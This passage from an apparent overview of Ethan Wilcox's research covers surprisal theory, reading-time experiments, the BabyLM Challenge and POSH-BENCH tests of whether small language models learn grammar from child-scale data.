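| Model | Estimated cost of one bit | Average gap between human and predicted slowdown | Sets where the prediction fell outside the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.0 ms | 95 ms | 7 of 16 |
| RNNG | 19.0 ms | 107 ms | 8 of 16 |
| GRNN | 8.8 ms | 117 ms | 9 of 16 |
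| JRNN | 0.5 ms | 126 ms | 12 of 16 |

The "human range" is the 95% confidence interval around the human average. JRNN's result is less informative than the others because, at half a millisecond per bit, it could hardly predict a large slowdown anywhere. GPT-2 is a fairer test. At 12 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 100 milliseconds requires a difference of about 8 bits, which means the ungrammatical word must be roughly 300 times less probable than the grammatical one.

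Wilcox and colleagues considered two other explanations. The straight-line relationship might break down for very surprising words, but other Maze experiments had found that it continued beyond 20 bits. Switching to a made-up alternative might itself slow readers down, but readers were slightly faster with made-up alternatives at ordinary points in the sentence, and the comparisons used made-up alternatives in both the grammatical and ungrammatical versions.

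The models' errors were largest for clefts, filler–gap dependencies and garden-path sentences, which first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. People slowed down little or not at all at some words, such as "himself" after a singular noun with a plural noun nearby, so there was less slowdown for the models to predict.

### Is the theory wrong, or are the models?

The slowdown a model predicts depends on both its probabilities and the theory that turns them into reading times, so either could be wrong. Processing an ungrammatical word may involve extra work that surprisal doesn't measure, such as going back to repair the interpretation. Or perhaps surprisal theory is right and people find these words far less probable than models do.

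Wilcox, Vani and Levy didn't think their results ruled out the theory. They calculated how much larger the effect of surprisal would have to be for a model's predictions to fall within the human range 90% of the time. The factor was 4 for GPT-2, 11 for RNNG and 23 for GRNN (a caption in the same paper gives a figure nearer 10 for GRNN). They suggested that a model might reach the human range if it kept only a few interpretations of a sentence at a time, because a word that fit none of them would then be much more surprising.

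Most of the later argument has been about garden-path sentences. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" makes them reconsider. Surprisal from standard models predicts only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the resulting slowdown in self-paced reading, where people press a key to see each word. In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026) compared how people read such sentences across four experimental methods and concluded that surprisal from large language models is not enough to explain how people read them.

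To defend the theory, Yoshida and colleagues adjusted three sizes of GPT-2 so that their surprisal values better matched human reading times on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". When tested on sentences with different ambiguous verbs, the adjusted models captured the human slowdowns. They also predicted ordinary reading better than before and kept their general language abilities. Training on one type of garden-path sentence also helped with other types.

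This shows that one set of probabilities can account for both ordinary reading and garden paths, but not that people have those probabilities. The researchers trained the models on reading times, so the models could have learned to assign low probabilities to words where readers slow down to repair an interpretation. Yoshida and his co-authors recognized this problem and asked what evidence could falsify surprisal theory. An independent measure of people's expectations would help, but asking people to complete sentences is least reliable for the very improbable words at issue.

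### Why readers look back

About 10% to 20% of eye movements during reading go backwards. In a 2024 article in *Cognition*, Wilcox, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell studied where these movements land. According to one account, called reanalysis, readers return to a word that no longer seems to fit. According to the other, called reactivation, they return to a related word to confirm their interpretation.

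As Wilcox describes the study in *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, the team used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one word raises or lowers the probability of another:

PMI = log₂ p(word | other word, rest of sentence) − log₂ p(word | rest of sentence)

The value is positive when two words are associated and negative when each makes the other less likely. The team estimated these values with models from the BERT family, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They checked whether the values helped predict the number of backward movements between each pair of words, beyond what surprisal, length, frequency and distance explained.

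Positive values helped, but negative ones had an inconsistent effect. The result held in three English datasets and in a sample of other languages, which supports reactivation as the more common reason for looking back in ordinary text. Readers may still reanalyze garden-path sentences, but these are probably too rare in the texts for the effect to show up.

### Do better models predict reading better?

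If surprisal theory is right, a model that predicts words more accurately should also predict reading times better. Early evidence from English supported this. In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020), Wilcox, Gauthier and their co-authors tested more than two dozen models and found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better it generally predicted reading times. A 2021 study of Japanese, led by Tatsuki Kuribayashi, did not find this pattern.

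Wilcox, Meister and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages* (2023), which won one of Wilcox's two awards that year. They trained 104 transformers, eight for each of thirteen languages, on amounts of text ranging from one million tokens to all the Wikipedia text available to them. Better models predicted gaze duration better in every language except Finnish and German. The correlations in the other eleven languages were very strong, although each was calculated from only eight models, which differed mainly in the amount of training text.

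Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that large English models that predict text better can predict human reading worse, and they examined why in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). One possible explanation was that the reading-time texts were already in the large models' training data. Wilcox and colleagues tested this by adding half or all of their eye-tracking texts to models' training data. Predictive power barely changed, from 0.0183 without the texts to 0.0176 with all of them. This makes the explanation less likely, although much larger models may memorize more.

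The amount of training data can explain why the two sets of results differ. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models of modern size fitted human reading best after about two billion tokens, then fitted it less well as they continued to improve at predicting text. The full English dataset that Wilcox and his co-authors used for their Wikipedia models has about 1.97 billion tokens, and the other languages have far fewer. Their models would therefore all have been in the range where getting better at predicting text also improves the fit to human reading. Current chatbots passed that range long ago.

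Oh and Schuler blamed the decline mainly on the huge amount of training data. This makes sense if a model trained on thousands of times more text than any person has read can easily predict rare names and phrases that readers find hard to predict. It also means that a language model's accuracy doesn't show how well it represents a reader's expectations.

### Layers and memory

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and its predictions normally come from the last one. Researchers can also convert the activity of an earlier layer into probabilities. So even if a large model's final predictions are a poor match, its earlier layers might still contain information that fits human reading better.

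Kuribayashi led two papers on which layers of a language model best predict human reading, and Wilcox was the last of four authors on the second, from 2026. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) summarizes both. In the first, earlier layers were better at predicting fast measures such as gaze duration, and later layers slower ones, including Maze responses. In the second, earlier layers better predicted ordinary reading, while later layers better predicted the difficulty of complicated sentences. So no single layer was best for everything, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that derives reading times from one probability per word.

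*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) similarly found, across eight English reading datasets and ten models, that people read a word more slowly if the model settled on its prediction in a later layer, even when the words were equally surprising. The final probability therefore leaves out something relevant to reading, though the layers don't necessarily correspond to stages in the human mind.

Surprisal also says little about the effort of remembering an unfinished sentence. In "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president", a reader who has reached "Mary" is still waiting for three verbs and two gaps. A standard grammatical theory counts this as five units of storage cost. Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, proposed a measure in bits that doesn't require a grammar. For each earlier word, they hid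 it from BERT and measured how much the predictions about the rest of the sentence changed. The storage cost is the sum of those changes:

storage cost = Σ D(predictions with the earlier word ‖ predictions without it)

*D* is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that Levy used. A word that is very informative about what comes next takes a lot of effort to process because the reader needs to keep it in memory.

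The measure gave sensible results on 30 artificial sentence pairs of each type. Sentences like the one about the reporter averaged 303 bits in total, compared with 251 for versions that didn't interrupt one clause with another. When the researchers added the measure to a baseline that already contained surprisal, it improved predictions for all five reading measures they tried, which came from two large English datasets. On its own, the grammatical count improved predictions for only two of the five.

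The two measures mostly explained different parts of the variation, so the new one doesn't replace the old. For one reading-time measure, which includes time spent rereading earlier words, higher storage cost went with shorter times, the opposite of the expected effect. The calculation also treats BERT's predictions for the hidden future words as independent of each other, which Kajikawa and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

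### A "productive but modest role"

In *Going Beyond "Humanlike"*, Wilcox used the eleven-language study, the Maze study and the study of backward eye movements to argue for a position between two others. The first treats trained models as theories of language. Steven Piantadosi, for example, argues that a model's parameters come to embody such a theory, and compares this to the way scientists model hurricanes and pandemics. The second holds that models have nothing to contribute to linguistic theory. Arguments for it include Chomsky's distinction between probability and grammaticality, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that models can't understand meaning, and the objection that a big matrix of numbers explains nothing.

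Wilcox gives models a "productive but modest role" as tools for testing theories that people have proposed. On this view, a model is mainly a way of estimating statistics, and it needn't process language as people do. Under surprisal theory, reading time depends on probability, and a model can supply the probabilities in eleven languages at once. It can also supply quantities that were previously hard to estimate, such as the association between two words in a particular sentence. Wilcox thinks a fairly small model is enough, with about 120 million parameters and two billion training tokens. Oh and Schuler also found the best fit to reading times with a model of that size and amount of training.

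Using language models as tools for estimating expectations suits the study of backward eye movements particularly well, because the competing accounts made different predictions about word associations, which the models could measure. The Maze study is harder to fit with this approach, because such a tool is of limited use for testing surprisal theory if nobody knows whether its estimates are off by a factor of ten. Wilcox also describes large models in his slides as poor models of how people read unusual sentences.

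He also predicts that language models will draw researchers toward theories about word statistics, because those theories have become easy to test. The storage cost study gives a reason to be wary of this shift. Its grammatical count still improved three of the five sets of predictions after the researchers had included the measure from BERT, but the count is much harder to calculate for large collections of text.

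## Training models on as much language as a child hears

Most of the models in Wilcox's experiments learned from far more text than any child does. Since 2023, he and his colleagues have tried to fix this by training models on about as much language as a person hears while growing up.

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for training models on about as much language as a child hears. A child in the United States typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as many.

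### What a fair test requires

A neural network's success counts against the poverty of the stimulus argument only if the network has no relevant advantage over children. Wilcox and his co-authors considered several differences. Networks are at a disadvantage because they only observe language and can't talk to anyone while learning. But they also receive text already divided into words, while children hear a continuous stream of sound. The researchers judged this advantage too small to matter for grammar and meaning.

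They thought the amount of data did matter, because a network trained on thousands of times more sentences than a child hears may encounter many examples of a construction that children almost never hear. They therefore set a minimum condition that the network should see no more examples of the construction than a person typically would.

The content of large training sets is also a problem. About 17% of Llama 3's training text was computer code, and text from the web probably includes linguistics textbooks that discuss the sentences used to test the models. Companies often keep their training data secret, so nobody outside can check. Researchers can search a small training set for such sentences and remove them.

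Wilcox and colleagues also wanted smaller training sets for studies of reading, but 100 million words is probably too few, because Oh and Schuler got their best results with two billion tokens.

The article also gives engineering reasons. Many languages don't have trillions of words of text, so their speakers need methods that work with less. Small models are also cheap enough for a university to train, and researchers can try riskier ideas because a failed experiment costs little.

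### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition based on this argument. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organizers score the models on the same tests, which include BLiMP's minimal pairs, language-understanding tasks and questions about everyday knowledge. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) lists Wilcox among the five primary organizers of the first round, and he has helped organize every round since.

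Entrants can collect their own text or use the organizers' collection. In 2025, the 100-million-word version had about 29 million words of child-directed speech, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of Simple English Wikipedia. The rest was mostly adult conversation.

LTG-BERT, a BERT-style model designed for small amounts of text, won the first round in 2023. Some of the best models that year came within a few percentage points of human performance on tests of grammatical acceptability. According to a talk abstract on Underline, a site that hosts conference recordings, some entries outperformed leading large language models. More passes over the training text helped. Curriculum learning, which usually means giving the model easier text first, was less effective, even though it resembles a child's experience more closely.

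*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the second round, for which the organizers released improved text and a collection of captioned images. The winner, GPT-BERT, builds on LTG-BERT and is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. No entry in the image track beat the organizers' baseline models.

More passes over the data again improved scores, which favored teams with more computing power. In 2025 the organizers therefore limited the number of words a model could process, including repeats, to 100 million in Strict-Small and one billion in the other tracks, enough for ten passes over a full-sized training set. They also argued that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were unrealistic for a child.

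Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, with Wilcox thirteenth of fourteen authors, found that computing power did not fully explain the scores under these rules. The limit itself may have contributed to this, since it made the teams' computing budgets more alike. Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, but changes to the model's design or training objective worked best. The winners included:

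- a diffusion model, which generates text by refining it over several steps
- a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word
- a model that learned by reinforcement from interaction with a teacher model

The last of these came from a new track in which a larger model could correct or grade the learner's sentences. Entries beat the baselines in this track and in Strict-Small, where the baselines included GPT-BERT. But scores were generally higher in the ordinary Strict track than in the new one.

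A teacher also makes a model less useful for the argument about innateness. The rules hid the teacher's internal numbers and probabilities from the learner and capped the number of words the learner received. But one permitted teacher was a version of Llama 3.1, whose corrections reflect training on trillions of words. Children also learn from fluent speakers, but those speakers learned from a human amount of language.

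*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round would add a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Languages need different amounts of text to express the same content, so the organizers adjust the word limits for each language. According to the BabyLM Challenge website, images and teacher models no longer have separate tracks, but entrants can use both in the English tracks. The limit of ten passes remains.

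BabyLM has both an engineering goal and a scientific one, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out. The two don't always favor the same model, because a competition rewards high scores however a team gets them. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledged that the successful methods of 2023 were often implausible as accounts of human learning. A participant in the 2024 round wrote more optimistically in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* that some inspiration from human language acquisition can improve learning.

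### Removing the evidence

A model can have a good average score and still fail on rare constructions, which matter most for the poverty of the stimulus argument. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza, Schneider and Wilcox test these constructions directly with POSH-BENCH, a set of 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
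|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Binding concerns which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. In the example, the word has to refer to "the girl", the subject of its own clause, not "the boy". The "wanna" rule concerns when "want to" can contract. "Who do you want to laugh?" asks who should do the laughing, so there is a gap between "want" and "to" that prevents them from contracting.

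Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. The researchers therefore built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters of it transcribed speech. They added a 100-million-word set with a larger share of written text to represent early adolescence.

The researchers then removed the direct evidence for the four phenomena from the three smaller sets, meaning sentences that support the correct rule and contradict the tempting wrong one. These made up about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and about 0.07% for binding. A model trained on the filtered text has to learn the rules from other kinds of sentences. In a second version, they put the direct evidence back at its natural rate.

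They trained three transformers with GPT-2's architecture on each training set. A model passed an item if the grammatical sentence had lower average surprisal per token than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words, filtered | 50 million, filtered | 100 million, unfiltered | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 95% |
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 79% |
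| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 44% |

The transformers scored significantly above chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words with no direct evidence. Yang and her co-authors concluded that the models had learned hierarchical structure from indirect evidence alone, which challenges the claim that children's input is too poor to learn from. Current large models do very well on the tests. GPT-5.4, for example, scored above 90% on each of the nine subtypes.

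Two of the four results, those on question formation and "wanna", are weaker than they look. The researchers also trained a 5-gram model, which can't represent hierarchical structure. With 10 million filtered words, it scored 61% on question formation, better than the transformers, and 77% on "wanna", about the same as them. Some of the pairs must therefore contain local clues. "Who do you wanna laugh?" has five words, so a 5-gram covers the whole question. The two "wanna" questions also differ in meaning, which makes their probabilities harder to compare, as Hu and Wilcox's work on minimal pairs explains.

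The results for islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformers beat the 5-gram model on both. On binding, though, 53% is barely above chance, and the models needed much more text to do well.

The models failed most clearly on question formation, the classic example in the innateness debate. Their accuracy didn't improve with more text, and at 100 million words it was no longer significantly different from chance. The original GPT-2, which has the same design, did much better after training on 40 gigabytes of text, so models of this design can learn more of the pattern from enough data.

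Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, for example, accuracy rose from 72% to 76% on islands but fell from 65% to 62% on binding. This suggests that the models learned mainly from indirect evidence. Direct evidence might still help children, who may get more from a few examples than a transformer does. The researchers noted that sentences outside their definition of direct evidence could still contain important clues.

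The type of text also mattered, but the paper is inconsistent about how. The authors report that child-like text worked better than Wikipedia for binding, question formation and "wanna". But their accuracy figures for the transformers show the opposite for question formation, at every size. At 100 million words, the models scored 60% after training on Wikipedia and 52% after training on child-like text. Wikipedia worked less well for "wanna" because the word hardly ever appears there. The same problem may explain the original GPT-2's low score.

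### How children compare

The researchers compared the models with results from earlier studies of children.

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct islands (clauses with "after" and similar words) | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Complex noun phrase islands | 55% (ages 3–4) | 93% (ages 4–5) |
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
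| Binding | 58% (ages 4 to 4½) | 89% (ages 6 to 6½) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the children produced sentences or acted out what they heard, while the models only had to choose between two sentences. A child who has to produce a question can go wrong in many ways, so 38% doesn't mean young children do worse than chance.

The rate of improvement is more informative. Children go from uncertain to mostly correct on binding in about two years, and by then they have probably heard well under 100 million words. The transformers were still at 73% after 100 million. Yang and her co-authors concluded that either the input contains structure that current models can't use, or children have something more than the models' kind of statistical learning. That could be innate knowledge of grammar, or general abilities such as understanding what a speaker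 is trying to say.

### Does the amount of data matter for islands?

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had concluded in their island paper that the amount of training data made little difference. On POSH-BENCH, however, accuracy on islands rose from 68% with 10 million words of training data to 82% with 100 million, and the original GPT-2 reached 95%.

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of models. Every neural network in the island paper had trained on at least 90 million tokens, so that study couldn't detect improvement below that level. It also compared networks with different designs, which could have hidden the effect of data. The POSH-BENCH transformers trained on 100 million words have the same design and size as the smallest GPT-2, so the gap between 82% and 95% is good evidence that data still matters beyond the amount a child hears. The rise from 10 million words is weaker evidence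 because the researchers used a smaller network there.

The measures also differ, and POSH-BENCH's is easier to pass in one respect. The missing object after "seeing" in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" makes the sentence improbable whether or not the model has learned island constraints. The four-sentence method in the island paper controls for this.

The stricter test that small models failed comes from *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, models trained on BabyLM text did not learn adjunct islands or *wh*-islands, as in "What did the girl see whether he likes?" In POSH-BENCH, the transformers did better on these two types than on islands inside complex noun phrases. So whether small models appear to have learned islands depends heavily on how researchers test them.

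### Three attempts to help the learner

If children learn better than transformers, giving a transformer a more human-like inductive bias might close the gap. Yang and her co-authors tried three such biases, all with the 10-million-word training set.

One group of models was trained on strings of matching brackets before any English text. Brackets can nest inside each other like clauses, so this might prepare a network for hierarchical structure without teaching it any grammar. Another group, called Tree-Planted Transformers, received much stronger guidance. Software first identified the grammatical relations in each training sentence, and training then pushed the model to attend to words that were close together in that structure.

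The last bias imitates a young child's limited memory. Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that a small working memory might help children by keeping their attention on short stretches of language. To simulate this, the researchers reduced the model's attention to distant words early in training:

attention weights = softmax(usual scores − *r*ᵗ × distance)

Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Here *t* is the number of passes over the training text, and *r* was 0.6. When *r*ᵗ is 0.6, the score of a word five places back drops by 3, which cuts its weight relative to the current word by a factor of about 20. After ten passes, *r*ᵗ is about 0.006, so the penalty has almost disappeared.

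The tree-based models did best on three broad grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP, and the models with limited memory came next. On POSH-BENCH, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The tree-based models improved on binding and question formation but not on islands. Combining bracket training with limited memory improved performance on islands.

The authors suggest that learners may need several biases working together, or that other ways of building in the same biases would work better. They tested each bias with a single set of training choices and only at the smallest data size, so the results don't rule out any of the underlying ideas. The tree-based result is also of limited use to either side of the innateness debate, because its benefits came from a parser, a program that had learned from sentences analyzed by people, which no child has access to.

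### What makes a language learnable?

Researchers can also study learning by changing the language instead of the learner. In a 2026 study, Yang, Wilcox and their co-author looked at function words such as "the", "of" and "that", which mainly carry grammatical information. They found that across 186 languages, function words are very frequent, reliably go with particular structures ("the" with a noun, for instance), and tend to mark the edges of phrases.

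They then trained models on altered versions of English in which function words lacked some of these properties. The models learned grammar more easily when function words kept all three properties, and frequency and the link to structure mattered more than position at the edge of a phrase. This offers a partial explanation for how indirect evidence could be enough, because ordinary sentences are full of small, common words that reveal their structure. However, these experiments altered only English, and what helps a network learn may not help a child.

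The 2025 paper by Yang, Aoyama, Yao and Wilcox tested language models on languages unlike any that people speak. Critics, including Chomsky, have argued that we can learn nothing about human language from the models because they would learn an impossible language just as easily as a real one. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on several real languages and on altered versions, some with their words scrambled. The models mostly predicted the real languages better, but not always. They also showed no clear preference for the orders of nouns, adjectives and numerals that real languages use over orders that no known language has. The models therefore share some human preferences, but only weakly, which complicates the island paper's claim that networks are almost neutral learners.

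### Public discussion

The August 2026 *MIT Technology Review* feature is titled "Kids outlearn AI—and we still don't know why". Wilcox appears to have made no public statements on AI risk, safety or policy.

Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, repeated Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank's comments from the article. Frank said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words, while a GPT-2 model trained on 30 million words would be a "nonsense generator".

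The POSH-BENCH models trained on 30 million words are close to Frank's example, and they scored 72% on islands and 58% on binding. Frank's description and these scores can both be accurate, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than producing a sensible one. BabyLM's scores come largely from tests in which the model compares or classifies existing text, so a model could score well and still be unable to hold a conversation with a three-year-old.
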